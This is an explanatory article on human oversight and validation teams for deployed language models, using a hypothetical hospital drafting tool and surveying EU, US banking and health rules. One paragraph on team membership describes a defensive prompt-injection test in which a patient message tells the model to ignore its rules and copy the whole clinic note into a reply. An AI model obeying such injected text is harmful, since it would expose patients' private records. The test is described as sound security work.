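# Human oversight and validation teams for deployed language models

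## What is an oversight team for a deployed language model?

An oversight team for a language model is a group within an organisation that reviews the model before anyone relies on it, tests its output, and monitors it for as long as it is in use. Some organisations call this group an AI governance committee. The team examines the whole system: the model, the instructions staff give it, the records it can read, the people who act on its output, and the people affected by the result. Some organisations do parts of this work because the law requires it, and others because they have seen problems arise without it.

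A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which its maker fits to an enormous body of text. Given the text so far, the program computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It gives a passage of $T$ tokens the probability $P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. Further training turns this into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a fluent sentence is true. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on who is accountable for such systems, contrasts a database, which returns nothing when it holds no matching record, with a language model, which returns text either way. Current assistants can hedge or decline to answer, but their tone is not a reliable sign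 of whether they have grounds for an answer.

### Why one approval is not enough

Nobody can list in advance everything people will type into a language model or everything it might write back, so testers can only check a sample. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite two mathematical results on the errors that remain. One shows that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent facts at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that occur only once in that data. The other shows that any computable model must get some inputs wrong. These results rule out a test so good that the organisation can stop looking for errors afterwards, but they don't give an error rate for a particular clinic or bank.

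The system also changes after approval, so the version an inspector examined may not be the one running the following week. Its developer replaces the weights, safety filters and standing instructions, and the organisation using it edits its own instructions and the documents the model consults.

Agents make oversight harder. An agent is a model with access to tools that let it search a record, book an appointment or send a message, and use the result to choose its next step. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the risk of such systems increasingly comes from how people combine models and tools, what permissions the system holds, what it remembers and how its actions chain together. Testing the model alone misses most of this. Microsoft sells software for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless,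 because people can correct a draft before using it but may not see an agent's mistake until after it has acted.

### A hospital that drafts replies with a model

At a hypothetical hospital, patients write to their clinicians through an online portal about test results, side effects, refills and forms. A language model drafts 10,000 replies a month. The hospital requires a clinician to read and correct each draft before sending it.

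Hospitals want such a tool to reduce clinicians' workload. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians handle up to 20 messages a day and spend 50 minutes in the inbox, 37% of it outside working hours. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes the design of a pilot of such a tool at Stanford Medicine. Stanford sent selected messages to Epic, its electronic records supplier. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using instructions for that category, the patient's message, items from the record such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician could start from the draft or from a blank reply. The pilot excluded messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments, and messages that someone else sent on the patient's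 behalf. Suppose the imaginary hospital copies this design.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Models have improved a good deal since then, so those edit rates may not apply to current models. Better drafts also make oversight harder to verify, because when a clinician sends a draft unchanged, the log does not show whether she read it and agreed or barely looked at it. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it.

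### The reader, the team and the board

"Human oversight" can mean several different jobs. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often uses the term without specifying who reviews, what evidence they rely on, and what authority they have to overrule.

The clinician who reads a draft can catch an error in it but is badly placed to see a pattern across drafts. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 10,000 drafts a month omit a warning that the patient needs. If 200 clinicians share the inbox, each sees such a draft about once every two months and takes it for an isolated mistake. The oversight team can look across all the drafts, find the common cause and have someone change the instructions. It can also check whether clinicians have enough time to read every draft, as the hospital's rule requires. At one minute per draft, that takes about 167 hours of clinical time a month.

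The governing board, meaning the hospital's directors or trustees, does neither job. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), in its position paper on the Three Lines Model, says a board should decide how much risk the organisation will take, give management responsibility and resources, and oversee how management uses them. The board might decide whether to let a model draft medical advice at all, but it would not grade the drafts.

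Opinions differ on how much of the work the team should do itself. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* (RAI stands for responsible AI) reports 12 experts' answers to this question. Eleven described some mixture, with a central team accountable for standards and individual departments responsible for carrying them out. This is opinion from a small panel. Its most useful warning is that the central team will have responsibility without authority unless the organisation spells out decision rights. Scope also matters, because a team that must review every use of AI becomes a bottleneck, while one that reviews only official AI projects misses other uses.

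### Developers and deployers

A developer trains a model or supplies it to others. A deployer uses the model in its own work or products. One company can be both. In the Stanford pilot, OpenAI had trained the models, Epic chose them and built them into its records software, and Stanford made the result available to clinicians. Epic, rather than the hospital, decided which sorting model to use, and reasonably picked one that kept down cost and computing power.

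A developer that trains a model can see and change the training data and the weights, and it has the results of its own tests, but it does not normally learn what happened to the patient. The hospital has the messages, the drafts, the clinicians' edits, the complaints and the medical record, but neither the training data nor the weights. It can change its instructions to the model, the records the model may read, the kinds of message the model receives and the staff who check its work. It can also switch the tool off, but it cannot repair a fault in the weights. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete view of how such a system behaves, which is one reason why a supplier's test results cannot replace the deployer's own.

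Banks learned that purchased models need checking from software much simpler than a language model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its *Risk Modeling* (2000) calls it a misconception that purchased models need no checking because they have "met the market test". Banks that did check them often found material errors.

### The three lines

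Many large organisations divide risk work into what auditors call the three lines. People in the first line run the service and manage its risks day to day. At the hospital, the manager of the messaging service arranges schedules so that clinicians have time to read the drafts. The oversight team belongs to the second line, which sets limits and challenges the people who run the service. One of the team's tasks is to sample drafts each month and compare the rate of unsafe ones with the limit. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board. An auditor checks that every change to the tool over the past year had a recorded approval before it went live.

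The IIA describes these lines as roles, not departments. They operate at the same time, and one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties. The second line remains part of management no matter whom it reports to, so an oversight team is never fully independent of the executives whose projects it reviews, though direct access to the board makes it more independent.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how AI companies could adopt the scheme. At the time, the large technology companies did not appear to use it. He also set out the objections to it. People in the first line may gain more from taking risks than from reducing them. The second line may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that it sees only what they choose to show. Several layers of checking can also lead everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. Schuett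 did not think these objections ruled out the scheme, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces harm, even though three quarters of the internal auditors in a large 2015 survey reported that their organisations followed it. To avoid depending on what the first line chooses to show, the hospital's oversight team should draw its own sample from the logs instead of accepting one picked by the messaging service.

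### Validation, monitoring and residual risk

In validation, people who did not build the system test whether it is fit for its stated use. The result holds only for that use, so a tool validated on adults' refill requests in English has not been validated for a parent's message about a child's fever. Monitoring continues the checks after launch, as patients, software and staff habits change. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and a named person must accept or refuse it.

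Bank regulators have written the most developed guidance on the first two. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with the OCC and a third agency, acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. It expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, so anyone who applies it to a language model does so by analogy.

Regulators have also changed their position on how independent testers must be. In 2000 the OCC wanted validators to be as independent as possible from the people who built the model. Under the 2026 guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The guidance still calls for "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about change. This approach suits a hospital where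 only a few people know how to test a language model, but it also makes it easier to comply on paper without a rigorous review.

### Where the idea came from

Medical research had review bodies before language models did. *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* (Homedes and Ugalde, 2025) traces them to 1953, when the US National Institutes of Health began to require panel approval for clinical research in its own facilities. *The role of HRECs in regulating medical research* (Eckstein, Kaldor and Stewart, 2025) starts with the same agency's 1963 guidelines. The Public Health Service's *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (1966) extended the requirement to outside institutions. A university that wanted a grant had to have each project reviewed beforehand by a committee with no vested interest in it, keep written records of the decisions,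 and watch for later changes in the research plan. Congress wrote these committees into law in 1974 as institutional review boards. Eckstein and colleagues cite Sarah Babb's count that the 1981 regulations ran to over 10,000 words, more than double the 1974 version.

Banks adopted independent model review after suffering losses. The OCC had seen managers rely on mistaken estimates, with serious consequences for their banks. Its 2000 guidance called for independent reviewers to document their tests before a model entered production, and for internal audit to verify that every model had been reviewed. It also called for review of every later change, because changes can introduce mistakes and even a modest adjustment to a model's assumptions can hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit.

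The question became public in technology companies in 2014, when researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment that had altered the emotional tone of users' news feeds. The researchers treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recounts critics' objection that academic standards require much clearer communication. Microsoft founded a review committee, Aether, in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, an account on the website of the committee's co-founder Eric Horvitz, a working group proposed in 2017 special review for any project whose use or misuse had a significant probability of injuring someone, damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities, or restricting human rights. An Office of Responsible AI later took over the reviews. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) notes that Google,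 Facebook, DeepMind and the policing-equipment company Axon also had ethics teams or advisory boards by 2021.

The volume of this work has grown. Microsoft (2021) counted just over 200 reviews of sensitive uses in the 18 months from July 2019. In the 12 months to June 2026, Microsoft counted more than 450, over 30% of which involved agents. It also counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in that period. These counts don't measure how much harm the reviews prevented.

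### One proposal, from request to later review

At the hospital, the director of outpatient clinics files a request to have the model draft replies to adult patients who write in English. A clinician will read and send each reply, and the records supplier will provide the model. The director also names the manager who will run the service.

A member of the oversight team sorts the request by how much harm the tool could do. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a similar process. An employee entered a face-recognition proposal through a central intake tool, and a designated colleague gathered the facts and looked for guidance from past cases. Proposals without a precedent go on to a specialist group. The hospital has no precedent for this request, and a wrong answer about a medicine could injure someone, so the request gets a full review.

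The team opens a hazard log, which lists each way the tool could cause harm, along with its rating, safeguards, owner and status. In one entry, a doctor changes a dose by telephone after the last clinic note, so the draft repeats the old dose. The safeguard is to also give the model the current medication list. In another entry, a patient mentions chest pain in the last line of a message about an insurance form, and the sorting step files the message under paperwork.

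Clinicians and analysts who did not help set up the tool then test it on several hundred past messages, including some chosen for their difficulty. The drafts about test results are acceptable, but those about medications are not. The proposal then reaches the launch gate, which it cannot pass without a recorded approval. The team approves the tool for two clinics and excludes medication questions. The chief medical officer, whose refusal would have kept the tool off, signs for the residual risk, which is mainly that a tired clinician will sometimes send a bad draft.

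After launch, the team reads a random sample of sent replies each month, tracks how often and how quickly clinicians send drafts unchanged, and follows up on complaints. It has the authority to suspend the tool immediately, without first persuading the department that requested it.

In the fifth month the records supplier announces a newer model. The team repeats the validation tests before the hospital switches, and finds that the new drafts are longer and that the advice to call if symptoms get worse is harder to spot. The hospital changes its instructions and tests again. In the eighth month the outpatient director asks whether the model could send appointment confirmations by itself. No one would read the confirmations before they were sent, and the tool would become an agent, so the team treats the request as a new proposal with its own hazard log.

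After a year, the team compares the record with the original request to see how much time clinicians saved, which of the listed hazards occurred, and whether any unlisted harms occurred. Internal audit checks the approvals separately, and the board receives both reports. The team could narrow or withdraw the approval, but it decides to renew it, add a third clinic, and continue to exclude medication questions.

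## Which laws and standards require one?

No US federal statute requires a private hospital to have an oversight team for a drafting tool, so a hospital that sets one up does so mostly by choice. Existing rules rarely mention a committee. They require something narrower, such as a person able to overrule the system or an executive accountable for it, and the organisation has to work out what group of people could meet that requirement. The clearest requirement to form a committee applies to large US federal agencies, which the White House budget office told in 2025 to convene AI governance boards.

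The consequences of ignoring these instruments also differ. Breaking a binding law can lead to a fine. Supervisory guidance, which regulators write for the firms they inspect or for their own inspectors, carries no penalty by itself, but it influences what inspectors ask. Organisations usually adopt a voluntary standard because a customer or insurer wants them to, or because their managers find it useful.

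| Instrument | Addressed to | Force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Binding law | Not yet applicable; starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | In use; the duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Binding law | In force since January 2026 |
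| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Supervisory guidance | Current, but excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC examiner framework | Examiners of US national banks | Supervisory guidance | Current since November 2026 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | US health care organisations | Voluntary | Published September 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary, with certification | Published December 2023 |
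| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | Published January 2023 |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, unless it profiles people. AI is also high-risk if it is a product regulated under product safety law, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. Many medical devices meet that test.

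If the hospital with the drafting tool were in France, a step that sorted patients by urgency might count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage. Annex III does not list replies to patients, but the software could be a medical device under EU law if the supplier intended the drafts to inform diagnosis or treatment. A tool that handled only forms and appointments would probably fall outside both categories. Drafts about test results are harder to classify, and the hospital would need legal advice on them.

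Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can do this by building safeguards into the product or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. The design must let those overseeing the system understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

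Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act sets no qualification, rank or number of training hours, so each deployer has to interpret these words for its own use. At the hospital, a competent overseer would be a clinician who can recognise a wrong dose, and her training would cover the errors this tool tends to make. She would have the authority to discard a draft without asking anyone. Support mostly means time to read each draft, so a hospital that allows ten seconds per draft has not provided it, even if its policy requires a full reading.

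The rest of Article 26 requires more than a clinician reading drafts can do. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the developer and the authorities. The deployer can organise this work as it likes, but someone has to look across many outputs, so a large deployer will probably end up with a group much like an oversight team. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

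The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review puts medical devices and machinery in the later group, so a French hospital whose drafting tool counted as a medical device would have until August 2028.

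A system put on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. A language model may not stay exempt for long, because developers often replace the weights.

The delay covers only part of the Act. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists two sets of duties that began on 2 December 2026, neither of which concerns who must oversee a system. The first set is new prohibitions, and the second is transparency duties for older systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video.

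### Rules for developers of the largest models

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The AI Act's duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

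That chapter sets out the governance duties and covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The signatory must divide responsibility for these risks among identifiable people and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. In the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, a board committee oversees the whole process. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors them. An audit function reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. This is close to the three lines, but adds the condition that the second-line executive cannot also be in charge of building the model.

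California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves more to the company's discretion. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it and how the company reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model. The company must also give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and report on those concerns to its officers and directors every quarter.

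The statute requires the company to follow its own published framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't prescribe a committee, its members or its powers. A company could therefore promise little and comply easily, although regulators, journalists and rival firms can read what it promised.

The hospital is a deployer, so neither instrument applies to it. If it were in California, another of that state's statutes, AB 3030, would apply. Since January 2025, health facilities there that use generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information have had to attach a notice and explain how to reach a person. The hospital could omit the notice if a licensed clinician had read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives the hospital a reason to include a clinician in the process, but the hospital wouldn't have to show that she catches errors.

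### Guidance for banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, detailed guidance on model review for American banks. In April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices.

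In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners want banks to name who is responsible at each stage of a model's life and to deal with conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who validate them. Internal audit should judge whether the process works, without repeating the validation. The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete when the business need is urgent, provided the bank considers tighter controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring.

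SR 26-2 covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that answers customers' questions, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving." A footnote says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out, so the bank still has to govern its chatbot, but without specific instructions from SR 26-2.

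The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, shows no such request. One may still exist, because the list skips number 2026-14, which would fall within a week of that bulletin, and the other two agencies publish through their own channels. The closest item on the list is a September request for comments on third-party risk, a different subject that still matters to banks that buy their models.

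On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, along with their future potential, so the term covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

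Its central idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-following program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the two forms of human control that examiners will look for. A human "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it. A human "on the loop" watches the system run and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The hospital's clinicians are in the loop when they approve drafts. If the model sent appointment confirmations without approval, the hospital could at best have someone on the loop.

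The framework also describes accountable executives, an inventory of systems and approval at important stages, but nearly always as things a bank "may" do. Morrison Foerster concludes that it creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The framework's practical effect depends on what examiners ask. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

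American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article written before the November framework, gives a reason to take even unenforceable guidance seriously. The US Government Accountability Office had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule for congressional review, although the agencies issued it as guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking for a bank's testing framework and its "effective challenge". The questions regulators were asking by October fit that prediction.

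### Standards for hospitals and for everyone else

The closest thing to a rule for the American hospital is the joint guidance issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. They ask health care organisations to set up a formal AI governance structure that includes people with technical experience, and to update the governing board regularly on how the tools perform and what harm they may have caused. They also ask for checks of each tool after launch, staff training, and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events. The imaginary hospital's team would satisfy much of this.

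Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited. Six months before it appeared, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Making shiny objects illuminating* that the Coalition's recommendations were not mandatory and might ask for more than hospitals could manage. The Joint Commission's involvement gives the newer document more weight, since hospitals know that an accreditor can later turn advice into a requirement. A small hospital with no data scientists would still struggle to follow the guidance.

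ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities and authority, including responsibility for reporting on how the management system performs. The organisation must ensure that the people doing the work are competent, carry out internal audits, and have top management review the results. An annex adds controls on AI roles and on how staff can report concerns, though an organisation may omit a control with a justification. The standard does not require a committee. An outside auditor can certify that the management system meets the standard, but the certificate does not cover the quality of any model's output, so a certified supplier could still sell the hospital a tool that leaves warnings out of its drafts.

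The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and offers no certificate. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the organisation documents roles, including who oversees each system and how. Two of its provisions are more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, should take part in regular assessments, and somebody should have the responsibility and the means to switch a system off. Legislatures can also give the framework legal weight by referring to it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI.

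### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require meaningful human involvement. All of them assume that officials can tell good advice from bad. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly cannot. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice, and often make the combined decision less accurate than the algorithm's alone.

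His second point is that such a rule protects the agency and the vendor when the overseer fails. Both can defend a flawed system on the grounds that a human makes the final decision. The blame then falls on the official who approved the output, who may have had little time to review it and no way to see how the algorithm reached it. In Green's view, requiring human oversight can therefore be worse than not requiring it, because it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected.

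Much of this applies to the hospital, where the main safeguard is that a clinician reads every draft and her name is on the reply. But Green was writing mainly about risk scores and similar predictions, such as the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, which an official has no quick way to check. A clinician can compare a draft with the patient's record, although Article 26's requirement that she be competent doesn't ensure that she will do so on a busy afternoon.

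Green still sees a use for human oversight, but he would shift the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject that case. A private hospital has no equivalent public review, but it can require the same evidence.

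Institutional review has an advantage because reviewers can state in advance what would count as failure. Of the 100 drafts a month that omit a needed warning, clinicians might catch 95, leaving 5 patients with a bad reply, or only 60, leaving 40. A rule that a clinician must read each draft permits both outcomes. An oversight team can set a minimum catch rate, measure clinicians against it in a trial with known errors, and refuse approval if they fall short.

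A committee can fail in the same way as an individual reader. The *American Banker* article notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, and warns that an AI committee can make a risk look as if it has been dealt with when it hasn't. Green's objection applies fully to such a committee, because its approval makes the system look safe when nobody has tested whether that approval is a reliable sign of safety.

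Existing laws and standards do little to require evidence that human oversight works. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest among the binding laws, since it requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively". But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires deployers to measure how many errors their staff catch. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations assess their human oversight arrangements as well as document them, but it is voluntary.

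## Who should sit on the team?

One way to choose the members of an oversight team is to start from the errors the tool could make. Any careful clinician would notice a draft addressed to the wrong patient. Membership matters more for errors that only someone with a particular kind of knowledge would notice. Each of the seven roles below covers errors of that kind, and one person can sometimes fill two roles. The hospital and the failures described are invented.

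### What each member would notice

The accountable executive at the hospital is the chief medical officer, who signs for the residual risk. She sees budgets and staffing plans that the rest of the team does not. Suppose the outpatient director expects the tool to save time and adds two appointments to every clinician's afternoon. Clinicians would lose the time they were going to spend reading drafts, and the people who test drafts would never learn of the change. The chief medical officer also sees purchases across departments, so she would be the person most likely to find out if the dermatology clinic already had a rival drafting tool. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, warn that separate buying decisions leave nobody with a view of the whole organisation's risk. They add that an institution may itself be liable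 for negligent implementation or oversight.

A privacy officer checks whether a draft could reveal private information to the wrong person. For example, a patient asks when her next blood test is due, and the draft, which draws on her last clinic note, correctly explains that the test is part of her HIV follow-up. Her brother, who helps her manage the portal account, reads it. A doctor checking the draft for medical accuracy would find nothing wrong. The lawyer reads the contract and finds that the supplier may keep patients' messages to improve its product.

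Neither legal staff nor analysts can work alone. In an undated article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the head of data privacy at the software company Collibra writes that most legal and compliance staff need analysts to tell them whether a model's data is good and its output accurate. Lawyers can also make legal mistakes when they don't understand the technology. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes European data protection officers who demanded consent that the law did not require, and ethics committees that confused giving researchers access to data with transferring it to them.

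On a team that reviews medical answers, the domain expert has the knowledge to catch errors that other reviewers might miss. Suppose a man asks about his blood test, and the model's draft reassures him that his creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 1.2 and within the normal range. A hurried reader would see that the number is normal and might miss that it was 0.8 a month earlier. A kidney specialist would notice the 50% rise, which can be a sign of kidney damage even when both values are normal.

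The practitioner is a nurse who answers portal messages every day. One draft includes advice to call the clinic if the swelling gets worse. The advice is medically sound, but the patient will read it at six on a Friday evening, and the clinic doesn't answer its phones until Monday. The nurse knows this because patients complain to her about it. She also knows that the screen shows only the first six lines of a draft unless the reader scrolls down, and that few people do so at the end of a shift.

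A machine-learning engineer would check what text reaches the model. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital changes the layout of its clinic notes and the accuracy of its discharge-summary tool falls below the 95% threshold. The director in that example goes back to the earlier version while engineers repair the new one. At the hospital with the drafting tool, a similar change could keep the section with the doctor's latest instructions from reaching the model. The drafts would still read well, so clinicians might take weeks to see that the errors were connected.

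Security is a separate skill, and a small hospital may have to borrow or hire a security engineer. The patient's message is part of the model's input, so anyone with a portal account can write instructions to the model. The engineer would test this by sending a message that tells the model to ignore its rules and copy the whole clinic note into the reply. The harm from such an attack is limited while a clinician reads every draft, but the attack would matter much more for the automatic appointment confirmations that the outpatient director wants.

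The independent validator examines how the project staff got their results. Suppose the staff report that 20 of 400 test drafts were unsafe, or 5%, which is under the team's limit of 6%. The validator asks where the 400 messages came from and learns that the staff had used half of them while writing the model's instructions. Only 4 of the unsafe drafts came from that half. The other 16 came from the 200 messages the staff had not used, a rate of 8%, which is a better estimate of what patients will receive. To prevent a similar problem, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), advises federal agencies buying AI to make sure that vendors do not train their systems on the test data.

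A representative of the people affected can notice harm to patients who never receive a draft. The tool drafts replies only to messages in English. Clinicians answer those messages first because they are quicker, so patients who write in Spanish now wait three days for a reply they used to get within one. The team's charts cover only drafted messages and don't show this delay. One patient cannot speak for all the others, so the hospital could appoint two members of its patients' council, pay them for their time, and ask them to gather complaints from groups they don't belong to.

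### Why a domain expert cannot stand in for a practitioner

The kidney specialist and the nurse fill separate roles on a hospital's team, although both are clinicians. The specialist knows whether a statement is true, and the nurse knows how it is used in daily work. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical nurse who uses a model to draft wound care instructions. The standard advice is correct, but it is no use to a patient who has limited dexterity or nobody to help at home.

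Another of their hypothetical cases shows why expert testing can make a safeguard look better than it is. A model writes a discharge summary that lists a medicine as continued when the doctor had stopped it. A resident in a hurry skims it, misses the error and signs. The patient's own physician keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient ends up back in hospital. An expert examining the same summary during validation would probably catch the mistake, because she would have time and would know her task was to find errors. If the team used her performance to predict the resident's, it would overestimate how many errors the review step removes.

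A nurse can't replace the specialist either, because the nurse may have no reason to question a normal creatinine result. A specialist could do both jobs if she still answers her own messages every day, unlike a head of department who last worked through the inbox five years ago.

### Three real memberships

The University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, began with a separate working group for each AI tool. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) report in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* that each group had the right expertise for its tool, but nobody had a view of all the tools together. The health system then set up one committee for clinical AI, which commissions a sub-committee for each application. Like the working groups, the committee draws on physicians, nurses, data scientists, information technology staff, quality specialists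 and academics. It added a law professor and staff from the diversity and equity office, and it keeps in touch with the hospital's bioethicists.

By 2022 the new structure had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. All were predictive tools, including ones for sepsis and falls, rather than language models. Liao and colleagues, who work at the university and its health system, concede that the committee may not hear about AI that a supplier builds into a larger product without advertising it as an algorithm. It could miss, for example, a drafting tool that arrives in an update to the records software.

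Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed 29 articles (their abstract counts 35 frameworks) and combined the recommendations. They propose a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinical experts, ethical and legal experts, and patients or others whom the tool targets. A recommendation needed support from only two articles to be included. The list shows what authors agree on, but the review does not compare hospitals that followed the advice with hospitals that didn't.

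More usefully, Hussein and colleagues scale their advice to an organisation's resources. A small practice may have no committee and leave decisions to its existing leaders, though they suggest that any health system using AI should ideally have at least a basic committee with clinical and IT members. A regional system should have a multidisciplinary committee with defined roles, and a large academic centre should have an executive for AI and specialised sub-committees. They also cap an organisation's overall rating at that of its weakest area, so a hospital with an excellent committee but no monitoring after launch still gets a low rating.

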